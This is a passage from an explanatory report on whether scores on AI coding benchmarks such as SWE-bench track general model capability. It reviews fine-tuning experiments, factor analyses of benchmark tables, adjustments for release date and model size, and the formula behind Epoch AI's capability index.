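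Shibaev and colleagues tested this on Django, which supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and so should favour models tuned for that benchmark. They took 359 of its methods (short units of code) and had models write each one from a description, finish it from the first half, or repair a broken version. They also used 341 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They tested seven public models that other teams had tuned on this kind of repair work, with gains of 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench.

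Across the seven models and four other tests, scores fell relative to the untuned originals in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Tuning had raised SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench. It gained 2.5 points on writing methods but lost 5.0 on finishing them, 7.2 on repair and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench. Shibaev and colleagues also tuned two models themselves, on one Django task at a time. Each tuned model improved on the task it had trained on, but scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

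Some of these losses have little to do with programming. On the Django tasks, 47.2% of the newly failed answers from the public models had formatting or parsing errors, often because the model replied as if it were still operating an agent's tools. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so changes of two or three points mean little.

An experiment in the paper's appendix complicates its argument. The researchers had SWE-agent-LM-32B and the untuned original work as agents to write the same Django methods, with ten steps each. The tuned model got 39.6% right and the original 8.6%, although without the agent set-up they were nearly level, at 66.6% and 64.1%. So the benefit of tuning carried over to a different task, as long as the model worked as an agent. The tuning seems to have mostly taught the model how to operate the tools, since the original could already write most of the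 methods.

This helps reconcile the paper with the high correlations in Yu and colleagues' data. Yu and colleagues' three benchmarks all require a model to work as an agent, so a model that handles tools well scores higher on all of them. Their ten models also come from several laboratories and differ in size and training, whereas each of the seven tuned models differs from its original only by narrow extra training. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most coding tasks, but they object to using one benchmark to choose between closely matched models.

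Their own results for eight commercial models support that. Across the three Django tasks, the rank correlation is 0.55 between writing methods and finishing them, 0.26 between writing and repairing them, and 0.17 between finishing and repairing them. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first at finishing methods and last at repairing them, although Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 score within a point of it on repair. Eight models are too few to show that any of these correlations differs from zero, or that they are truly lower than those in Yu and colleagues' data.

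The evidence on tuning is narrower, because the tuned models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and their extra training covered one kind of work. Frontier laboratories train much larger models on many kinds of work at once. A model of theirs that scores higher on SWE-bench is therefore more likely to have improved on other coding tests too, though readers can't tell from that score alone whether it has.

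## Whether factor analyses find one general capability

Pairwise correlations between benchmarks don't show whether they all have one source. Factor analysis, the usual way to find out, replaces many test scores with a few underlying dimensions and measures how much of the variation between test-takers each dimension accounts for. Psychologists developed it for mental tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, and the largest dimension, general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

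Since 2023 several groups have applied factor analysis to AI models, and most report one dominant dimension. A small example shows why this doesn't imply that a coding score, as a measure of that dimension, predicts how good a model is at everything else.

### From a table of scores to a component

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one whose scores bunch together. The analyst then correlates each pair of columns, which gives a square matrix of correlations with 1s on the diagonal.

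Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could raise the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so k benchmarks have a total variance of k, and a component's share of the total is its own variance divided by k.

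Suppose that every pair of benchmarks correlates at the same positive value, r. No benchmark stands out, so the first component gives each the same weight, 1/√k. To get its variance, add up every entry in the correlation matrix (k ones on the diagonal and k(k − 1) copies of r elsewhere) and divide by k. That comes to 1 + (k − 1)r, and therefore

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If three benchmarks, one of them for coding, all correlate with each other at r = 0.7, a single dimension explains 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance in their scores. But the coding score explains only 49% of the variance in either of the others. The dimension explains more because it combines all three scores, including the one being forecast. Someone who hears only the 80% figure would probably overestimate how well a coding score predicts the other two.

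The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With r still at 0.7, two benchmarks give 85% and ten give 73%. Three uncorrelated benchmarks give 33%, because the three components split the variance equally. Percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Common factors, and how many to keep

Many studies use a related method, common-factor analysis, and the two give different percentages for the same data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, sets them side by side. The common-factor model is

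x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f its standing on a few hidden factors, L the table of loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor) and e whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, such as faulty tests or a skill that no other test needs. Principal component analysis has no e. It only re-expresses the scores, so its components absorb quirks and noise along with what the benchmarks share.

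If there is one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the example with three benchmarks, each loading has to be √0.7, about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 80% for the first component. But nobody observes the factor directly, so predictions have to start from a benchmark score. A coding score accounts for 70% of the variance in the factor, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance in another test, so the coding score accounts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the variance in that test, as before.

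The analyst also has to decide how many components reflect real dimensions, since any table yields as many components as it has benchmarks. Chance alone makes some components larger than others. With ten unrelated benchmarks and infinitely many models, each component would explain 10% of the variance, but with only 20 models the largest usually explains more than 20%. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst fills many tables of the same size with random numbers, analyses each one, and averages the sizes of the largest components, the second largest, and so on. The analyst then keeps a component from the real table only if it is larger than the corresponding random average.

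### Two early studies without coding tests

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, answering questions about a passage and solving arithmetic problems. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit to the data against the number of factors it uses. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (31%) and language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (17%).

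Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor. The solution scored 0.70 on one common index of fit, for which Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and got almost the same three factors.

The three factors correlate with one another at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, so they don't rule out a general factor. The average correlation is 0.39, and if all three pairs correlated at that level, a first component would explain about 59% of the factors' variance. An analyst who wanted a single number could have taken one more step and reported a general dimension.

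The language-modelling factor also depended on the choice of tasks, because it is based on four that test how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with lower scores on that factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher scores on reasoning (0.44). Later studies left such tasks out, so they could not have found this factor.

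*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covered far more models. It started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates to leave 591. The correlations among its 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

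They expected four abilities borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, but that model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one dimension, but models with one and two factors both fitted badly. The model they accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of nearly identical tests. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. This is lower than the roughly 75% that the equal-correlation formula gives for 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, mostly because common factors exclude the variance unique to each test and because the smaller factor accounts for some of the shared variance.

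Nine of the 12 tests are parts of a single exam, MMLU. Three of them, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are close to one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor. They also found no sign of a separate mathematical ability, and a mathematics test had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

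Neither study included a programming task, so neither provides direct evidence about coding. People who cite them as evidence that coding reflects a general ability are assuming that coding scores would have followed the same pattern as scores on the other tests.

### Epoch's general component and "Claudiness"

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the source of the scenario in which developers work on each ability separately, did include coding. Burnham used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, he used its best score. Component analysis needs a complete table, so he estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

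The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Among the dozen benchmarks that make up most of the component, the weights are fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The programming tests in that group include Aider polyglot, a set of short exercises in several programming languages, with a weight of 0.29, SWE-bench Verified, with 0.23, and GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make existing software run faster, with 0.22. If Burnham rescaled the columns in the usual way, the share of a benchmark's variance that the component explains is proportional to the square of its weight. The component would then explain 93% as much of the variance in Aider polyglot as it does in GPQA Diamond, but only 59% as much in SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that people cite most.

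The first component's 50% share of the variance is also lower than the pairwise correlations would suggest. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks corresponds to a share of about 75%. A 50% share implies that the average correlation in Burnham's data is a little under 0.5, whether he had 20 benchmarks or the 39 in Epoch's index. A typical benchmark would then explain about 23% of the variance in another. The results could differ because the pairwise analysis used rank correlations and only benchmarks with enough models in common, while Burnham's table has more varied benchmarks and estimated scores.

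Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance. The largest weights are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
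| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague looked at the same list and said it matched Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so the component is called "Claudiness". The five models that score highest on it are all Claudes, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

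A high score on the second component means that a model does better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The component must have both positive and negative weights because it has to be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. The negative weights therefore don't mean that Claude models are bad at mathematics in absolute terms.

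No pure coding benchmark is among the seven largest weights, even though Burnham links the pattern to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. In this data, Claude models differ from the others mainly in their ability to act on a computer over many steps. The estimated scores could also have strengthened the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are estimated from theirs, which makes Claude models look more alike than the measured scores alone would.

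### One factor from 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, avoided most of the gaps by using only ten benchmarks with results for more than 100 models each. The scores cover 156 models and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. These are the loadings:

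| Benchmark | Content | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer terminal | 0.834 |
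| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.768 |

This is the strongest evidence that coding tests measure the same general capability as other tests. Two of the three highest loadings are for programming tests. In a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. LiveCodeBench should therefore correlate at 0.87 with GPQA Diamond (0.926 × 0.943) but only 0.77 with Terminal-Bench, so a model's score on programming contest problems would predict its score on science questions better than its score on terminal tasks. Kearns points out that tests can be said to measure a specific skill only if they correlate more with one another than with other tests. The coding tests here don't appear to meet that condition.

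The same loadings imply weaker correlations between other benchmarks. The implied correlation between Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam is 0.64, so Terminal-Bench would explain 41% of the variance in Humanity's Last Exam scores. Like other pooled figures, these correlations don't show that coding scores can separate two leading models.

Benchmarks that fall into separate groups can also produce one factor that explains 75% of the variance. For example, if five coding tests and five science tests correlated at the medians Epoch found (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), the first component would have a variance of 1 + (4 × 0.79) + (5 × 0.68) = 7.56, or about 76% of the total. The second component, which contrasts coding with science, would have a variance of 1 + (4 × 0.79) − (5 × 0.68) = 0.76, and the other eight would have 0.21 each.

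The contrast between coding and science is real by construction and more than three times as large as any later component. But the usual form of parallel analysis rejects it however many models there are, because the first component leaves little variance for the second, while the second component of a random table with ten columns always averages more than 1. A variant that compares only shared variance would probably keep the contrast with 156 models. Haznitrama and colleagues don't say which form they used.

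They adapted three psychological tests for AI models, and the results show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. One of the tests was Raven's matrices, a set of picture puzzles in which the model chooses which of eight figures completes a three-by-three grid. Scores on these puzzles were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model with open weights, solved 49% of them, GPT-5 solved 28%, and people solved 81%. The puzzles did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, though only six models had scores on both. If the analysis had included several tests like these, it might well have produced a second factor. However, the average across all three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so scores on even unusual tests partly reflect the general dimension.

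### Four axes, including an agentic one

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index gives each model four abilities instead of one. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) · S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the model's four abilities, the a's are how much the benchmark draws on each, d is its difficulty and c is the score from blind guessing. S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. None of the a's can be negative, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

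One reason for the extra axes was to place humans on the same scale. Most people find ARC-AGI's coloured grids easy and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking fits both. The researchers entered nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The four axes that came out are:

- **Fluid intelligence**, which ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT define best.
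- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning**, with GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities**, where SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index are among the three benchmarks that define the axis most purely.
- **Legacy question answering**, made up of older and largely saturated tests.

If this structure is right, a score on repairing large codebases predicts performance on paid remote work better than performance on science or abstract puzzles. That fits the informal clustering of Epoch's data, where SWE-bench Verified and GDPval were in the same group, and the agentic side of Claudiness.

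The evidence behind it is thin, however. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many arrangements of abilities and weights explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the fitting procedure settled on different sets of axes. The researchers had to require experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and to nudge each new release in a model family to be better than the one before. The runs still split between two answers with the first assumption alone, but they agreed on the axes once both were added, although four of the ten placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. A version with three axes never settled.

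The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than the one-axis version, and the added assumptions account for only about a tenth of the improvement. But the comparison includes the human groups, whose pattern of strengths one axis can't represent. Some of the improvement must therefore come from fitting humans and models together, and it isn't clear how much would remain if only models were included.

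The age of the tests could also affect the axes. The benchmarks that best define the legacy axis have no results from models released after mid-2024, so the axis may reflect a period more than a skill. SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index both date from 2025, and they may be similar partly because the same recent models were tested on them.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Rule for the number of dimensions | Dimensions | Where coding falls |
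|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Hull method | 3 | No coding test |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | No coding test |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second | On the general component, with SWE-bench Verified below average for the main benchmarks |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | Parallel analysis | 1 | High on the general factor |
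| Four-axis model | Not one fixed set: each reasoning setting counts separately | Agreement between repeated runs | 4 | SWE-Bench Pro on the agentic axis |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep. Parallel analysis gave Ilić and Gignac one dimension, but they needed a second to fit the data. In a study Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues analyzed 77 models on seven benchmarks, with coding scores from EvalPlus. They wanted to forecast scores on other tasks, so they kept three components, the number that forecast best, even though the first explained about 80% of the variance.

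The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Four tests of next-word prediction produced a factor in 2023, puzzles that are easy for humans formed a separate axis in 2026, and including nine parts of one exam made a general factor look stronger. More data would not settle the number of factors without some agreement on which tests to include. Analysts must also choose how to handle missing scores. They can drop models and benchmarks until the table is nearly full, estimate the gaps from similar models, or make assumptions about how abilities develop. Each choice favours some factor structures over others.

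The last source of disagreement is the set of models tested. The ADeLe Team, who promote an evaluation method with 18 abilities defined in advance, argue that factor analysis suits people because the structure of human ability is stable, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. Factors reflect only differences between test-takers, so an ability that nearly every model in the sample has, or nearly every one lacks, doesn't show up. Kearns adds that the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size.

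Models can have one to three underlying abilities and still have uneven skills, although the ADeLe Team call these claims inconsistent. A factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% that can come from uneven skills. In a sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones, that 25% can be larger than all the variance among the strongest models.

The point about shared abilities applies to coding, though. Because laboratories all train heavily on software tasks, their best models could reach similar levels of coding ability, and coding would then contribute little to any factor computed from those models alone. An analyst who saw coding's loading fall might conclude that it had separated from general ability, when the best models had only become about equally good at it.

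## How much of the general factor is release date and model size

Newer models usually beat older ones on every kind of benchmark, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. Either pattern alone can produce a general factor. If release date explained half of the variance in each of 12 benchmarks, and the other half were independent across benchmarks, every pair would still correlate at 0.5 and the first component would account for 54% of the variance. An analyst could then report a dominant general ability even though the 12 tests shared only a tendency for scores to rise over time.

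### Taking out the trend

To check for this, analysts fit a line that predicts each benchmark's scores from release date, then rerun the factor analysis on the residuals, the amounts by which models score above or below what their release dates predict. They can do the same with model size, usually measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). For the six invented models, this adjustment changes the correlation between coding and knowledge from 0.97 to −0.46.

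The correlation between two benchmarks that both improve over time has two parts. If date explains a share Dx of the variance in one benchmark and Dy in the other, and the residuals correlate at r′, then

r = √(Dx · Dy) + r′ × √[(1 − Dx)(1 − Dy)]

The correlation between two benchmarks can be split into the part release date would produce alone and the part that remains after accounting for date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five tests in the main analysis: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the short programming problems of HumanEval. Date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K and 72% in GPQA Diamond, so date alone would make the two correlate at 0.58. Their residuals correlate at 0.47, which adds 0.18 after weighting by the variation date leaves unexplained. The full correlation is therefore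 about 0.76, and three quarters of it comes from date.

Across all five tests, the adjustment lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between tests falls from about 0.88, the value that a 90% share implies, to 0.71, so a typical test explains 50% of the variance in another instead of 77%. HumanEval's residuals still correlate at 0.90 with those of GSM8K and at more than 0.75 with those of MMLU, so models that did well for their age on short programming problems also tended to do so on school mathematics and general knowledge.

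Krakauer describes the lost 13 points as "temporal inflation", but the adjustment also removes some real progress. If newer models' better training data and methods improve a real general ability, that ability will rise with release date. Suppose the tests share a single ability that correlates at 0.9 with each of them, and release date explains half of that ability's variance. The tests would correlate with one another at 0.81. Adjusting for date would remove half of the variance in the ability itself, and the correlation would fall to 0.68. With five tests, the first component's share would drop from 85% to 74%. That 11-point drop is similar to the one in Krakauer's data, even though the ability in this example is entirely real.

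The fall in the share therefore can't show how much of the general factor is spurious, but the adjustment does show how strongly test scores correlate among models of the same age. Someone choosing between current models needs the adjusted figure. A forecaster predicting whether coding and other abilities will keep rising together shouldn't remove the trend, because it is what she is trying to predict.

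### Model size among open models

Model size is a more direct explanation than release date, since laboratories build larger models to get better ones. But they rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so the studies of size use open models, which anyone can inspect.

Kearns took 4,395 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, with their scores on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them, and none is a programming test. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. One task then explained 23%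 of the variance in another task's ranks instead of 41%, and the variance of the largest dimension fell by a fifth.

Kearns's view that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size rests mainly on a comparison of two factor analyses. The standard analysis produced a single dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. The second let an AI model's size influence its abilities and also treated the relation between ability and score as S-shaped. It produced no dominant factor, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

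However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation and no information about size, and its two largest factors had shares of 41% and 37%. The change in scoring scale removed the dominant factor, so the comparison doesn't show that size was responsible. Size also accounts for only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor's scores.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and reached a different view of the general factor. It analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning, but again not coding. In its preferred statistical model, each answer depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to the question's benchmark. The paper then estimated how much each factor rises with the AI model's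 size, controlling for differences in training and in who submitted the model.

A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52 and the one for mathematics by 0.13. The other four specific factors changed by less than 0.1. If this is right, larger models score higher on GPQA mostly because they are better in general, with almost no extra gain in whatever is specific to GPQA. The link between size and the general factor was also very stable across kinds of model. Hardy and colleagues put its reliability at 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the link between size and raw scores, though they caution that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable.

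Training choices affected the specific factors far more than size did. Models set up to take instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. Heavy training on code could similarly raise a coding-specific factor without raising the general one, but neither study can test this because neither includes a coding benchmark.

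Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor after controlling for these influences. About 90% of models in the top tenth of the original leaderboard stayed in the top tenth, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

### Release date on a frontier leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the date adjustment to recent models and to benchmarks that include coding. Zhu, at Oxford, copied the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026, when it had 548 entries, each a model at one reasoning setting. A rule about missing scores reduced these to 421 entries on 12 benchmarks. The factor analysis uses only the 96 entries that had all 12 scores.

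Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything separate from general ability. The economic group consists of GDPval, two customer-service tests and Terminal-Bench, which most people count as a coding test. A harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks is in another group, "scientific coding", along with SciCode and a set of physics problems. Zhu acknowledges that this split is contestable.

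Before any adjustment, the benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and parallel analysis kept one factor. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance (9.53 out of 12). The second had a variance of 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to count as more than chance. Another criterion, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, favoured four factors.

Release date explained 50.5% of the variance in the models' scores on the general factor. To measure how much the adjustment weakens that factor, Zhu extracted three factors, because a single extracted factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor's share fell 14.9 points after the adjustment, from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had set a minimum drop of 15 points before the analysis, and so reports the test as failed.

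Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means very little. When Zhu repeatedly resampled the data at random, the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Zhu also discloses that the threshold was based on a mistake. Zhu had taken the fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns's factor models to be the effect of adjusting for size.

The drop varied with other analysis choices. It was 24.1 points with one entry for each of 89 models instead of one per reasoning setting. Among 58 entries with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), it was 16.5 points after adjusting for date and 9.3 after adjusting for date and compute. Zhu suggests that date and compute account for the same variance because later models are also larger. This overlap can't explain a smaller drop, since a regression on both removes at least as much of the variance in each score as a regression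 on date alone. More likely, the first factor's share is a poor measure of how much the adjustment removed, because it also depends on how the other two factors change. Using ranks instead of scores raised the unadjusted share from 74.5% to 94.5%, a bigger change than the date adjustment made.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation, 19 reasoning tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
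| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance, 5 tests | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 entries | Release date | First factor's share of common variance, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 89 models | Release date | First factor's share of common variance, 12 benchmarks | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the studies define the share differently. The general factor remains in every row, and parallel analysis still gives a single factor after each date adjustment. Date or size accounts for about half of the differences between models on the general factor, and models of similar age still differ along a common dimension. The adjustments are incomplete, because Krakauer and Zhu both subtract a linear trend, which leaves part of any nonlinear progress in the residuals.

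With one factor left after the adjustment, Zhu found no separate economic factor. The three-factor version, which parallel analysis doesn't support, does give some idea of where coding would fall if there were more dimensions. These are some of the loadings after removing date:

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
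| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SciCode | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

A loading can exceed 1 when the factors correlate with one another, as these do. The terminal tests group with professional office work, while programming for scientific research groups with science questions. The four-axis extension of Epoch's index also grouped agentic coding with paid remote work. However, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers loads at 0.69 on the first factor, so that factor isn't purely about doing work. The loadings are also imprecise, with an interval for GDPval from 0.44 to 0.99. Zhu's separate forecasting test gives some support for more than one dimension, but not for an economic factor in particular.

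### Whether the factor is weakening

Laboratories now train models to reason at length, use tools and write code. If they specialise in different things, a general factor that was strong in 2023 could be weakening, and averages over several years could hide the change. Krakauer argues that it is weakening, based on separate analyses of four periods with four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

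| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The first component's share fell from 92% to 64%, but the last period has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even unrelated tests produce a large first component. If four models took four unrelated tests, it would account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore almost no evidence for a general factor or for its decline. Krakauer calls the second dimension in this period "suggestive" and notes that parallel analysis can't be run on four models and four tests. The method kept only one factor in both of the 2023–24 periods.

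The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on only eight models in the first period and seven in the second. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73. With eight models, a single correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the true correlation could easily be the same in both periods.

Krakauer argues that release date can't explain this fall, because models in the same period came out only months apart. But the earlier period lasts 13 months and the later one six. MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year, so release date could have raised the correlations more in the earlier period. Krakauer also reports a statistically significant break in early 2024, but acknowledges that the test doesn't account for the overlap between its samples, each of which adds one model to the previous sample.

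By late 2024 leading models scored close to full marks on most of the four tests. This saturation could have shrunk the first component even if laboratories hadn't specialised at all.

The same problem affects the result that bears most directly on coding. Krakauer finds a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. HumanEval dates from 2021 and MMLU-Pro from 2024, so models with scores on both tend to be recent ones that solve nearly all of HumanEval's short problems. Nine models have scores on all six tests in that comparison, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.64 to 0.69. HumanEval's weak correlation with SWE-bench Verified also suggests that it is a poor guide to agentic coding.

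These data can't show whether the general factor is weakening. Zhu's sample is larger and more recent, and its first component still accounts for 79% of the variance in mid-2026, which makes a collapse unlikely. But that figure includes the effect of release date, and Zhu didn't analyse the 96 entries period by period. Settling the question would require scores for several dozen models released within a few months of one another, on benchmarks that none of them has saturated.

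## Capability indices and what they show about coding

Factor analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores. A capability index can work with missing scores because it assumes that one number describes how good a model is, and estimates that number from whichever tests the model has been run on. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the scores to estimate how much each test should count, while Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand.

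### How the ECI turns scores into one number

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three unknowns: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, the test with coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, in which the model writes machine-learning code for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08.

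| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML, because C − D is 4.6, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.37)) is 0.59. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI.

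The curve can also convert a score into a capability estimate, so the index can compare models that have never taken the same test. A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and another that scores 72% on ARC-AGI both get an ECI of about 150, so a model with 72% on ARC-AGI should get about 59% on WeirdML. The ECI always predicts coding scores this way, by estimating a capability from other scores and then a coding score from that capability.

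Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, because none of them can be observed directly. It starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow it. A benchmark is estimated to be hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute. A model's published ECI is the average of the values that remain plausible for it, with a 90% interval.

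A benchmark's weight depends on its slope and its noise, which the fit also estimates. Near the 50% mark, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If scores on both typically differed from the fitted curve by 10 percentage points, WeirdML alone would place a model to within about 5 ECI points, and ARC-AGI to within about 2. ARC-AGI would then have roughly seven times as much weight, because weight grows with the square of precision.

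Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale of the index, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

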